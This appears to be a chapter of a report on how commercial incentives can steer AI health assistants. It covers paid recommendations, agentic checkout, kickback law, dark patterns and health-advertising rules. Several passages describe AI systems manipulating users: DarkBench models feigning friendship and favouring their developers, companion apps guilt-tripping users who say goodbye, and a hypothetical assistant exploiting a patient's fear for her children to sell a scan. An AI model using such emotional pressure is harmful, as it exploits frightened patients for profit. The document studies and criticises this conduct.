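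In the model, integration can raise q, because an assistant that has read the patient's record can better judge what will suit her. It can also raise G, because prompt treatment is worth more than late treatment. But it raises c as well. A patient may still be better off with a well-informed adviser that takes a modest profit than with a poorly informed one that takes none.

The records, prescriptions and card details an assistant holds also make it harder for a patient to leave. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's honest market likewise assumes that the customer stays with the expert who diagnosed her, because a second diagnosis takes time and money, but it relies on prices that remove the seller's reason to mislead her. Those prices give the seller the same margin on everything it offers, and nothing obliges an assistant's provider to set them.

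Hospitals face the same temptation when they run their own assistants. Arielle Trzcinski of the research firm Forrester told Fierce Healthcare that healthcare organisations risk losing influence over patients' decisions if they are slow to offer such tools. Patients seem to trust these tools about as much as public ones. In Forrester's data, 26% would trust a tool from their own healthcare organisation for initial guidance on symptoms, and 28% would trust a public one.

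### Agents that pay

A shopping agent that can pay removes the pause between a recommendation and a purchase. OpenAI tried this with Instant Checkout, which it launched in ChatGPT in September 2025. Users confirmed their delivery details and paid the retailer without leaving the chat, and the retailer handled delivery and returns (Modern Retail, *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026).

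OpenAI charged merchants a 4% fee on these purchases, according to Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales*. This commission was small. It would be $12 on a $300 breast form and $4 on a $100 one. Adding the $8 difference to the model would lower the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.46. The fee alone does not show whether it ever influenced a recommendation.

OpenAI dropped the short-lived Instant Checkout in March 2026. In a statement quoted by The Keyword, it said merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the change to low take-up among merchants and a buy button that converted less than 1% of the time, against an industry average of 3–4%. Instacart was then the only company whose app inside ChatGPT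 took payment directly. Users buying from Shopify merchants check out on the merchant's own site, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*.

Amazon has gone further because it owns the store. Amazon (2026) reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Rufus, its shopping assistant, can track a product and buy it automatically when it reaches a set price. PPC Land reports that Rufus generated nearly $12 billion in additional sales in 2025. But agents still place very few orders, as the Black Friday figures showed.

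OpenAI's commerce policy bars prescription-only medicines and medical products, cannabis products and other controlled drugs from shopping in ChatGPT. That wording would not cover a breast form or compression sleeve sold without a prescription. The policy therefore excludes the products most likely to injure patients but allows many of those on which they are most likely to overspend.

A patient can also lose insurance cover for a product by buying it too quickly. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, covers breast forms after a mastectomy, and most private plans that pay for the operation must cover them too. Insurers often require a prescription and an approved supplier. An agent that finds the best retail price in ten seconds could leave her with a $300 bill that her insurer would mostly have paid.

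Automatic purchases are riskier for health products than for batteries, because a patient's needs can change after she gives the instruction. A woman might tell an agent in March to buy a supplement when the price falls below $20, then start a medicine in May that interacts with it. If the price then fell, an agent that only followed her instruction would still buy the supplement. A sensible agent would check with her before buying anything that her treatment could have made unsafe or useless.

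Subscriptions also increase what the seller earns from a single decision to buy. A patient who is worried about her cancer coming back might subscribe to a $30 monthly supplement and then forget about it for two years. At 10%, the seller's commission would be $72, compared with $3 for a one-time purchase. Regulators already pursue companies that make cancelling hard, but an assistant could do more harm by never suggesting that she cancel.

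Prescription drugs can also bring in regular payments. Pennic (2026), in *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States*, reports that One Medical offers weight-loss care in 48 states, at $39 for a message visit and $59 for a video visit, and that Amazon Pharmacy can deliver the drugs. People often take these drugs for years, so the refills can be worth much more to the seller than the visit. A clinician has to approve the prescription, which protects patients better than supplement buyers are protected, but the clinician works within the same business.

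A bundle can hide a poor purchase behind a good one. Suppose the right breast form is worth $60 more to a woman than its price, while a sleeve she probably doesn't need would lose her $20 on average. Buying both still leaves her $40 better off, so she may well accept the bundle and be pleased with it, even though buying the form alone would have left her $60 better off. An assistant should price the items separately and explain why each is included.

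### Fertility add-ons

For years, fertility clinics have sold anxious patients add-ons, which are optional tests and procedures on top of standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Clinics usually promise that these improve the chance of having a baby. In a 2018 survey by the UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), 74% of patients treated in the previous two years had used at least one add-on.

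One popular add-on was endometrial scratching, in which a clinician lightly injures the lining of the womb to help an embryo implant. Lensen and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomized Trial of Endometrial Scratching before In Vitro Fertilization*, assigned 1,364 women to have the procedure or not. The live birth rate was 26.1% in both groups. About a quarter of the women who had the scratch therefore had a baby, and any of them could have credited the procedure and sincerely recommended it to friends, but their recommendations would not have been evidence that it worked.

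The HFEA responded in 2017 with a traffic-light system that rated the evidence for add-ons, and replaced it in 2023 with a five-colour system. Green means good trials support the add-on, yellow means the evidence conflicts, and grey means there is too little good evidence to tell. Black means good evidence shows no effect, and red marks safety concerns or signs that the add-on lowers the chance of success. In 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces UK consumer law, published guidance telling clinics to be clear about the full price and the evidence for add-ons.

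These measures did not ban the sale of weak add-ons, and the HFEA has no control over prices. A patient desperate for a child may still buy one with a grey rating because it might work and she cannot bear to leave anything untried. Some will do so fully informed, which is their right. But with the ratings, neither the patient nor an honest clinic has to rely on the seller's account of the evidence.

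An assistant could show such a rating beside every recommendation with very little effort, so leaving out an independent rating where one exists would be hard to excuse. But most of what patients buy has no rating. No body like the HFEA rates breast forms, for example, and a trial cannot easily settle the main question about them, which is how a form will feel to a particular woman in hot weather.

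### Practice Fusion and the law on kickbacks

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made medical-records software that it long gave to doctors for free, funded partly by advertising. The software also displayed clinical alerts, such as a reminder that a patient was due for a vaccine. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve US criminal and civil investigations, in which the most serious matter was an alert about pain.

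According to prosecutors, Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create the alert. The drug company's marketing staff helped design it to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included those drugs. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, Bloomberg reported, so the sponsor paid less than half a cent per appearance. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

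The doctors thought the alert was clinical guidance. The government treated the arrangement as a crime even though they had medical training and could ignore the alert. A consumer assistant that took money to mention a drug at the right moment would do much the same thing to people less able to resist it.

The law behind the case, the federal Anti-Kickback Statute, makes it a felony to knowingly and wilfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for referring patients to goods or services that a federal health programme pays for. The same applies to payments for ordering, arranging or recommending them. The statute is not limited to doctors, so a software company can break it. Several courts have held that a payment is illegal if even one of its purposes was to induce such business.

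As worded, the statute could reach the provider of a consumer assistant. Suppose the maker of a breast form pays the provider each time the assistant recommends its product to a Medicare patient, and Medicare then pays for the form. This arrangement involves a payment, a recommendation and federal money, so the remaining question is intent. The statute does not apply if the patient pays for the form herself, which excludes most supplements and cosmetic treatments, and much of what people buy online. Some online sales may still involve federal money, since Amazon Pharmacy now supplies weight-loss drugs to Medicare patients under a federal programme, according to ARY News' *Amazon Pharmacy offers weight-loss drugs for $50 a month* (2026).

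A provider would probably reply that it sells advertising, and some courts would be sympathetic. In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a man who paid marketing companies to find Medicare patients for orthopaedic braces. The marketers did not control the doctors' decisions, and doctors rejected most of the prescription requests they received. The court held that payments to people without such influence over healthcare decisions were not kickbacks for referrals.

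A labelled ad below ChatGPT's reply looks like the marketing in that case. A paid recommendation inside the reply looks more like Practice Fusion's alert, particularly if the assistant has read the patient's records and she believes it is advising her. A court could then decide the case on how much the assistant influences the decision. The book experiment, in which a chatbot's persuasion roughly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored title, would help a prosecutor argue that the influence is real. No court appears to have ruled on this question for a consumer assistant.

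The anti-kickback statute is poorly suited to referrals to the provider's own services, because a company that recommends its own pharmacy and keeps the profit has not paid anyone for the referral. A separate federal law, the Stark law, restricts doctors from referring Medicare patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest, but it has many exceptions and applies to doctors, not assistants. A drug maker that pays an assistant's provider $5 per recommendation could therefore be committing a felony, while a provider that earns $20 by sending the same patient to its own pharmacy may be breaking no kickback law, even though its incentive to steer her is four times as large.

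## Emotional appeals and manipulative design

An assistant can also steer a patient without making a false claim, by stirring her fear or hope and then offering her something to buy. Advertisers did the same long before chatbots, but a television advertisement cannot respond to a particular viewer's fears. An assistant can, because patients tell it what frightens them, often in detail.

### Where support becomes selling

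Suppose a woman two years past a mastectomy writes to a private clinic's assistant at two in the morning. She has a check-up on Friday and can't stop thinking about her mother, who died of the same cancer. The assistant replies that many people feel this way before a check-up and asks whether she has noticed any change in her body. When she says she hasn't, it says that it is sorry about her mother and that her fear makes sense.

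The reply goes on: "You have been so brave, and your children need you here. A full-body scan would give all of you peace of mind, and we have one appointment left on Thursday." It changes from support to selling at "your children need you here". The text before that would have been worth writing even if the clinic sold nothing, but the rest pushes her towards a scan when she has no new symptoms and will see her own doctors on Friday.

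Most kinds of emotional pressure have an honest counterpart that sounds quite similar.

| Feeling | Warmth that helps her decide | Warmth that closes a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of recurrence | Explains which symptoms she should report to her cancer team | Says only a scan can make her sure |
| Hope | Describes how patients like her usually do | Describes one patient who did unusually well |
| Guilt towards family | Suggests telling her husband that she is worried | Says her children would want her to try everything |
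| Urgency | Gives a deadline that has a medical reason | Mentions a discount that ends tonight |
| Flattery | Says she has prepared good questions for her surgeon | Says women who take charge of their health choose the premium plan |
| Sympathy | Stays the same if she says no | Turns to disappointment if she says no |

Emotional language can also help patients. A woman who finds a new lump should feel some urgency, and an assistant that conveys this urgency can get her to ring her doctor. A ban on all emotional appeals that change behaviour would also prohibit that reply.

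Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *The transaction test*, propose a way to tell the two apart. Let M be what a feature is worth to a person and p the extra price. She makes an inconsistent choice if she buys the feature when p is greater than M, or turns it down when p is less than M. Let I equal 1 for an inconsistent choice and 0 otherwise. A design d fails the test if it produces more inconsistent choices than a plain design d₀:

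E[I(M, p) | d] > E[I(M, p) | d₀].

In one experiment, people chose between two entertainment packages, the cheaper of which sold the buyer's data to third parties. The researchers assigned each participant a value for data protection that was higher than the discount, and paid them the value of their package minus its price, so the protected package was always the better choice. With a plain design, 36% chose the cheaper package. Emotionally charged words and a coloured button raised that share by 18 percentage points when they favoured the cheaper package, and lowered it by 15 points when they favoured the protected one.

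The test is harder to apply to the woman's scan, because the assistant can change what the scan is worth to her. Peace of mind is a real benefit, and some people would happily pay for it. But if the assistant has just made her more afraid, she values relief more than she did before they talked. A researcher would have to ask her what the scan is worth to her before the conversation, because her answer afterward would be consistent with her choice.

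### Emotion in health advertising

Two American studies counted how often health advertisers appeal to emotion and how often they give the facts a buyer needs. *Creating Demand for Prescription Drugs* (Frosch, Krueger and colleagues, 2007) covers four weeks of prime-time and evening-news television recorded in 2004. *What are cancer centers advertising to the public?* (Vater, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) covers cancer centres' advertisements collected from magazines and television networks in 2012.

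| | Television drug ads, 2004 | Cancer-centre ads, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 38 ads, shown 103 times | 409 ads from 102 centres |
| Emotional appeals | 95% positive, 69% negative | 85% |
| Stated risks | About 86% | 2% |
| Mentioned costs or insurance cover | Not counted | 5% |

The large difference in stated risks comes from regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a television ad that names a drug and its use to state the major risks, and every such ad in the sample did. The remaining ads were "reminder ads", which may name a drug but may not say what it treats. None gave risks, and all appealed to positive emotion. The FDA's rule does not cover hospital ads for cancer treatment.

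Requiring drug companies to state the risks did not make their ads less emotional. Frosch and colleagues found positive emotional appeals in 94% of the ads that had to state risks. These ads always stated the risks in the later part but never at the very end, so they closed with promotion. Many ads told a story in which illness takes away someone's control over their life and the drug restores it. None presented lifestyle changes as an alternative to the drug, although such changes can help with several of the conditions.

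Cancer centres' ads appealed to hope more often than to fear. In Vater and colleagues' sample, 61% of ads evoked hope of survival, 41% described treatment as a fight or battle, and 30% induced fear. Nearly half included a patient's testimonial, usually about survival, but none of the testimonials described the result a typical patient could expect.

Alternative cancer clinics direct similar appeals at people who have few treatments left. *Advertising Alternative Cancer Treatments and Approaches on Meta Social Media Platforms* (Zenone, Snyder and colleagues, 2023) covers 310 paid ads from 11 clinics, collected over one week in December 2021. About two-thirds of the ads appealed to people with advanced or terminal cancer or few options, and a quarter directly claimed that the clinic's treatment could cure cancer or prolong life. The ads also emphasized how much the staff cared, in 26% of cases.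 One quoted a patient who had been crying when a clinician hugged her. An AI assistant can offer that kind of attention to every customer at any hour, at almost no cost.

More recent work covers social media, where the seller is often an influencer. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) examined 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests that healthy people rarely need, including full-body scans. Benefits appeared in 87% of the posts and harms in 15%. About two-thirds of the posts came from account holders with a financial interest, and the odds of mentioning harms were about a quarter as high in these posts as in the rest. The study did not count emotional appeals separately, but a third of the posts included a personal story.

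One of the five tests measures a hormone linked to egg supply, and sellers falsely promote it as a test of fertility. Of the posts about it, 84% came from people with a financial interest and 12% mentioned harms. *New Zealand law lags where dark patterns target the vulnerable* (University of Auckland, 2026) presents a case study of egg-freezing companies that target women who are anxious about their fertility. A woman who asks an assistant whether she has left it too late to have children reveals that anxiety in her first message.

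*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that US drug companies spent over $10 billion on direct-to-consumer advertising (ads aimed at the public rather than clinicians) in 2024, up from $6 billion in 2016. It also reports that television ads increasingly replace facts about the condition with emotion and scenes of an appealing life. Its example is a commercial for the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi that shows older people enjoying meaningful activities.

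*Critical discourse analysis of social media advertisements*, a study of ads for weight-loss drugs, found that their main appeal was medical credibility, such as FDA approval and clinical backing, rather than emotion. An assistant that sounds like a doctor can make the same appeal.

These studies describe what sellers say, so they cannot show how much emotional appeals increase sales. Frosch and colleagues suggest that such appeals may lead viewers to give less weight to information about risks, but they did not test this.

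### Experiments with dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design that gets people to do what they would not have chosen if they had clear information and could choose freely. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered nearly 2,000 American adults a data-protection plan that did not exist. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern. The page recommended accepting, and to decline, people had to click through to a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. People shown the aggressive version also had to sit through several pages about identity theft before they could refuse.

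In the plain version, 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% in the mild version and 41.9% in the aggressive one. The aggressive version made many people angry, so companies have some reason to avoid it. The University of Chicago Law School notes that the mild version more than doubled sales with much less backlash. A gently worded reply from an assistant may be closer to the mild version, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that the assistant treats patients fairly.

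A second experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal difficult worked best. Emotionally loaded wording worked moderately well, and messages telling people to act now did not increase purchases. That last result is only mildly reassuring, because the experiment offered data protection, which people rarely need urgently, while a patient with a check-up on Friday may feel she has a pressing reason to buy.

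#### Are vulnerable people easier to manipulate?

The evidence is mixed on whether vulnerable people are more susceptible to dark patterns. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to mild dark patterns. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, found strong evidence that dark patterns work on people in every group they studied, but only weak evidence that common markers of vulnerability, such as income and education, make much difference.

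Illness may still make a difference, because fear, unlike income and education, changes the night before a scan. Differences between groups are also hard to detect. With acceptance rates near 50%, a researcher needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting that a design raises acceptance by 10 points. To have the same chance of detecting that the effect is 10 points larger in one group than in another, they need about 3,100, even if the groups are the same size.

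Bogliacino and colleagues came closer to testing a temporary weakness in another experiment, with 7,430 people in six European countries. They put some participants under time pressure to simulate consumer vulnerability. Participants again chose between two packages, and one of the three dark patterns was a promotional message that played on emotions.

| | Poor choices with a plain design | Poor choices with dark patterns |
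|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 38% | 47% |
| Time pressure | 45% | 51% |

The dark patterns raised the rate of poor choices by nine points among people with time to think and by six among people in a hurry. The hurried group was slightly less susceptible by that measure, but it made more poor choices overall because haste alone caused some of its members to choose poorly. A confirmation screen made no significant difference in either group.

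The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) says that people in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to be harmed by pressure selling and subscription traps. They could suffer more harm even if they were no easier to persuade, since losing $200 is worse for someone who has stopped work for chemotherapy than for someone still earning.

*Physicians Treating Alzheimer's Disease Patients Should Be Aware that Televised Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* reports a stronger link between television drug advertising and drug use among older patients. They may be easier to persuade, but they also have more conditions that need treatment, which could explain the stronger link.

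The way people pay also seems to matter. According to Zac and colleagues, dark patterns work best when the user has to do nothing further, so people are more exposed to companies that already store their payment details. A shopping agent that holds a patient's card has the same advantage. If the patient had to find her card at two in the morning, she might decide to wait until after Friday.

### Friendly models and companion apps

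Language models readily take on the role of a friend. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Three of the models judged all the replies, and human experts reviewed the samples. On average, 48% of replies contained the targeted behaviour.

The category closest to emotional pressure is "user retention", which covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Favouritism towards the developer's products appeared in 29%.

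These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts invited the behaviour. Companies have also long since replaced all 14 models. Kran and colleagues tested the models without the private instructions that providers add to their consumer products, and none of the six categories covers using emotion to sell something.

Some commercial apps use emotional pressure without any such invitation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied six apps that offer an artificial friend, partner or wellness coach. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. For example, the apps tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving early or hinted at something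 the user would miss.

The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this. It is a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. Its example shows that a companion can let people leave, though one app is not enough to tell whether its business model or its wellness focus made the difference.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply differed slightly between the two experiments.

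| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user never gave it an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 70 |

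All five manipulative replies kept people talking. The most effective, a mild hint that made people curious, was among the least resented and didn't put them off the app. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

A health assistant could use the same hint to much greater effect. If it told a woman who was about to log off that it had noticed one more thing in her test results, she would almost certainly stay. It might have a good reason, such as an abnormal result that needs attention, but a provider could also use the line to introduce a supplement.

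In the study, curiosity and anger explained the extra messages people sent, while enjoyment and guilt did not. Many people also find it awkward to refuse a chatbot. In a review of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

Guilt may have failed here because the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A patient's guilt towards her children comes from a real relationship, so an assistant that mentions them could make her feel guilty even if she doesn't care about the assistant.

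Staying in a conversation is also different from buying something. The e-book experiment measured what people chose, but Salvi and colleagues found no significant link between emotional language and readers' choices. Nearly every sales pitch contained such language, leaving too few without it for a useful comparison, so emotional language may have mattered a great deal or not at all.

Tailoring the pitch to the reader was significantly associated with choosing a sponsored book. A patient may give an assistant more personal details to use than her favourite genres, such as her mother's death and the date of her next scan.

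### The missing test on patients

None of the studies cited here tested emotional selling by an assistant on patients, and Salvi and colleagues list health among the subjects for future research. The existing experiments make it plausible that such selling would work on patients, but they are not enough to estimate how well. There are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller effect than in those experiments.

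The effect could be larger for patients because their fear is real. Participants in the dark-pattern experiments had little at stake, and the companion in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues had only 15 minutes of small talk to draw on. A patient may also be buying a credence good, so she might never learn that the assistant frightened her into a pointless purchase.

On the other hand, a scan costs far more than a free e-book, and people think harder about large sums. Many patients also discuss such purchases with a partner or a nurse. Some have lived with an illness for years and recognise a sales pitch faster than a healthy volunteer would. The clumsier companion replies made people angry, which suggests that an assistant could lose a patient's custom by bringing up her children.

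Researchers could test emotional appeals by offering people who have finished cancer treatment a choice between two equally good free products, such as two soft post-surgery bras, and randomly picking which one the assistant promotes. The assistant would describe that bra plainly to half of the participants and appeal to the feelings of the rest. The effect of the emotional appeal would be the difference in how often the two groups chose the promoted bra. The trial would leave out fear of recurrence, because people don't buy bras to improve their chances of survival. However, it would be safer than frightening patients into buying useless scans, which would be unethical.

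## What health-marketing and consumer law forbids

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom stops an assistant's provider from earning money when a patient buys something. The law restricts what companies may claim about health products, how they may treat vulnerable people and what they may do with health data, and in some cases it requires them to disclose that someone paid. Legislators wrote most of these rules for advertisements, shops and websites. Some also cover what an assistant says, while others cover only ads shown beside its answers or only the company that sells the product.

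Suppose a woman halfway through chemotherapy asks an assistant to help her write to her employer about returning to work. The assistant drafts the letter, then adds, unprompted, that a certain brand of vitamin capsules "supports recovery". The manufacturer pays the assistant's provider for each mention, but the assistant does not tell her this.

### Health claims

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising for most health products other than prescription drugs. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which its staff wrote for businesses, starts from two principles: an ad must be truthful and not misleading, and the advertiser must have adequate evidence for every objective claim before the ad runs. Evidence for a health benefit generally has to come from randomised, controlled trials in people. Animal studies cannot replace such trials, and customers' testimonials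 are never enough.

The FTC considers what an ad implies as well as what it states, and interprets the ad as its intended audience would. Someone training for a marathon might take "supports recovery" in an ad for capsules to mean less soreness the next day. A woman on chemotherapy would plausibly take it to mean that the capsules help her recover from cancer or its treatment, so the maker would need trials showing that they do. Adding "may" or "helps" would not remove this requirement, because the FTC regards those words as too vague to convey that the evidence is thin.

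The maker may also have to warn her about interactions. In one FTC example, a herbal sleep aid is harmless alone but interferes with common medicines for anxiety and depression, and the seller should disclose that interaction. Some oncologists advise against high doses of antioxidant vitamins during chemotherapy, so the capsules could need a similar warning.

These rules apply to both an ad beside the reply and a paid sentence inside it, since the FTC counts almost any form of promotion as advertising. The maker would clearly be liable for a claim it paid for. The provider might be too, because the FTC says anyone who takes part in deceptive marketing can be liable, and it has pursued ad agencies, retailers and expert endorsers. For ad agencies, liability has usually depended on whether they knew or should have known that the claim was deceptive. No court appears to have decided what an AI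 provider should know about a sentence its model generates.

How much evidence the FTC can demand is also in dispute. Its guidance does not have the force of law, and *Misguided*, an article by Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises advertisers, argues that the FTC has been applying a drug standard to products that are not drugs. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the demand for at least one randomised trial to support claims that pomegranate products treat or prevent disease, but rejected a blanket requirement for two. Later that year, a court in New Jersey refused to hold Bayer to a similar standard for claims that a probiotic helped with constipation and bloating.

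The capsule maker would therefore argue that "supports recovery" is a general wellness claim, and the FTC would argue that it is a claim about a disease. The chat would support the FTC's argument because the claim was made to someone who had just mentioned her chemotherapy.

In the EU, by contrast, food and supplement companies may generally make only EU-authorised health claims. For example, a company may say that vitamin C helps reduce tiredness and fatigue if the product contains enough of it. It may use a general phrase such as "supports recovery" only alongside a specific authorised claim, and it may not say that a food treats or cures a disease. These rules cover commercial communications, which would include ads and paid sentences in an assistant's reply. They mainly bind the food company, so an authority would probably pursue that company first.

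The UK kept this system after leaving the EU. Its Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) also enforces an industry code under which ads must not discourage people from seeking essential treatment, or cause fear or distress without good reason. Under the code, advertisers bear the main responsibility. The ASA cannot fine anyone, but it can have an ad withdrawn and refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law.

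In Great Britain, the Cancer Act 1939 makes it a crime to take any part in publishing an advertisement to the public that offers to treat cancer, prescribe a remedy for it or give advice on its treatment. "Any part" is broad enough to cover a provider as well as a maker. But the Act describes advertisements as documents and announcements by sound, and it is unclear whether a private chat reply would qualify. The capsule maker could also argue that "supports recovery" does not offer treatment for cancer, though that argument would be hard to make for a claim that the capsules shrink tumours.

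### Advertising medicines

If the maker sold a prescription drug instead of vitamins, the FDA would regulate its ads. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, sets out the US rules in a petition to the agency. An ad must accurately describe the drug's side effects, who should not take it and how well it works, and must balance benefits fairly against risks. Television and radio ads must state the main risks in plain language, without distracting music or pictures. Companies do not need FDA approval before running an ad, so the agency usually sees it only when the public does.

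The statute applies to ads that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes someone else to issue. That covers a drug ad below an assistant's reply. It probably also covers a sentence in the reply that the manufacturer paid for, which would then have to include the risks. It would not cover a recommendation that a model makes unprompted and without payment.

The provider of an AI assistant might escape both the FDA's and the FTC's oversight of drug advertising. The FDA's advertising rules are aimed at drug companies, and KFF Health News' *With TV Drug Ads* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the FTC has no jurisdiction over drug advertising to the public. The FTC could still accuse the provider of deceiving users about its own service by presenting paid advice as impartial. It does not appear to have made this accusation about an AI assistant.

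#### The American crackdown

For years the FDA rarely objected to drug ads. KFF Health News counted 32 letters about non-compliant ads between 2019 and 2024. In September 2025 the agency announced a crackdown. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA sent more than 100 enforcement letters and thousands of letters telling drug companies to remove misleading ads.

The FDA has continued to send letters about drug advertising in 2026. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* describes letters in which the agency judges an ad by the overall impression it leaves on consumers. A company could therefore state every risk correctly and still break the rules. RAPS's *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug* reports that in August the agency accused Alar Pharmaceuticals of making misleading claims about an unapproved ketamine drug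 for depression.

The FDA also wants to change the rule that made television drug ads practical. Since 1997, broadcast ads have been able to state the major risks and refer viewers to a website or phone number for the rest, which is known as "adequate provision". HHS, the US health department, calls this a loophole. Levy and Wasserstein (2026) explain in *Coming Soon* that the planned rule would require a full summary of the risks in the ad itself, which could make commercials too long to afford. The government scheduled the proposal for December 2026, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expects a comment period of 60 to 90 days to follow. Ehrlich (2026), who writes for the drug-advertising industry, thinks a final rule could arrive as early as mid-2027.

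A chat window can display a long list of drug risks at almost no cost. A rule that ends drug commercials on television could therefore shift some drug advertising money to AI assistants, especially now that Google has begun testing drug ads in AI Mode. News/Media Alliance's *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* notes that digital ads use the same exemption as television ads, so the effect depends largely on how broadly the FDA drafts the change.

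Skadden (2025), another law firm, says the crackdown also includes more oversight of promotion on social media. Public Citizen says this oversight has not yet reached all sponsored posts, influencer deals and AI-generated health content, and that the FDA's draft guidelines on internet advertising date from 2014. In April 2026 the FDA asked Congress for the power to treat a drug as misbranded if its advertising creates a misleading impression of what the drug does, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

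#### The European ban

The EU's medicines directive and UK regulations prohibit advertising prescription medicines to the public. A European version of Google's test would be illegal, whether the ad appeared beside the answer or inside it.

Companies may advertise medicines that people can buy without a prescription, but the ads must not suggest that seeing a doctor is unnecessary, that the medicine is certain to work, or that someone's health will suffer without it. They must not rely on a recommendation from scientists, health professionals or celebrities. They also must not refer to recovery in "improper, alarming or misleading terms", which is close to what the assistant did. The vitamin capsules would normally count as food, but if a company presents them as a treatment for disease, they can legally become a medicine, and the company would then need a licence to sell them.

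In Europe, what an assistant says may count as medicines advertising even if nobody paid for it. In the *Damgaard* case (2009), a Danish journalist had promoted a rose-hip powder and said he was independent of its maker. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that information from an independent third party can be advertising if its purpose is to promote a medicine, and left national courts to judge whether it is. An ordinary answer comparing two statins would presumably not count, since it isn't designed to sell either. That is less certain if the assistant's provider has instructed it to mention one of them.

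### Should drug advertising to the public be legal?

The United States and New Zealand are the only developed countries that freely allow direct-to-consumer advertising of prescription drugs. In July 2026, Public Citizen asked the FDA to ban it, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*. Senators Bernie Sanders and Angus King have introduced a bill to ban it in every medium.

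Public Citizen mainly argues that the ads change what patients ask for, and that doctors often agree to those requests. It cites a review in which physicians granted 39% to 77% of requests for a specific drug, although they considered nearly half of those prescriptions potentially inappropriate. Drugs with little added benefit received 71.3% of television ad spending on the 73 most advertised drugs from 2015 to 2021. Public Citizen also points to Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker spent more than $100 million a year advertising and withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks.

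Defenders of drug ads say they tell people about treatments they might otherwise miss. Zywicki (2026), in *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, argues that the planned FDA rule would fill commercials with useless jargon and in practice ban them. He notes that the FDA expects "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". Ehrlich would rather the agency enforce existing rules, because companies can correct the faults it identifies in its letters.

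One experiment supports both sides. Kravitz and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, sent actors to doctors to portray either major depression or a milder reaction to stress. Actors portraying major depression received acceptable care in 56% of visits if they requested nothing, 90% if they requested an advertised brand, and 98% if they asked about medicine in general. But for the milder condition, where a drug was of doubtful value, requesting the brand raised antidepressant prescriptions from 10% of visits to 55%.

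Patients who needed treatment benefited from asking for it, whether or not they named a brand. In 1997 a patient might have first heard of a treatment from a commercial. Now she can ask an assistant what to raise with her doctor, so the case for informing patients through ads is weaker, unless the manufacturer has paid for the assistant's answer.

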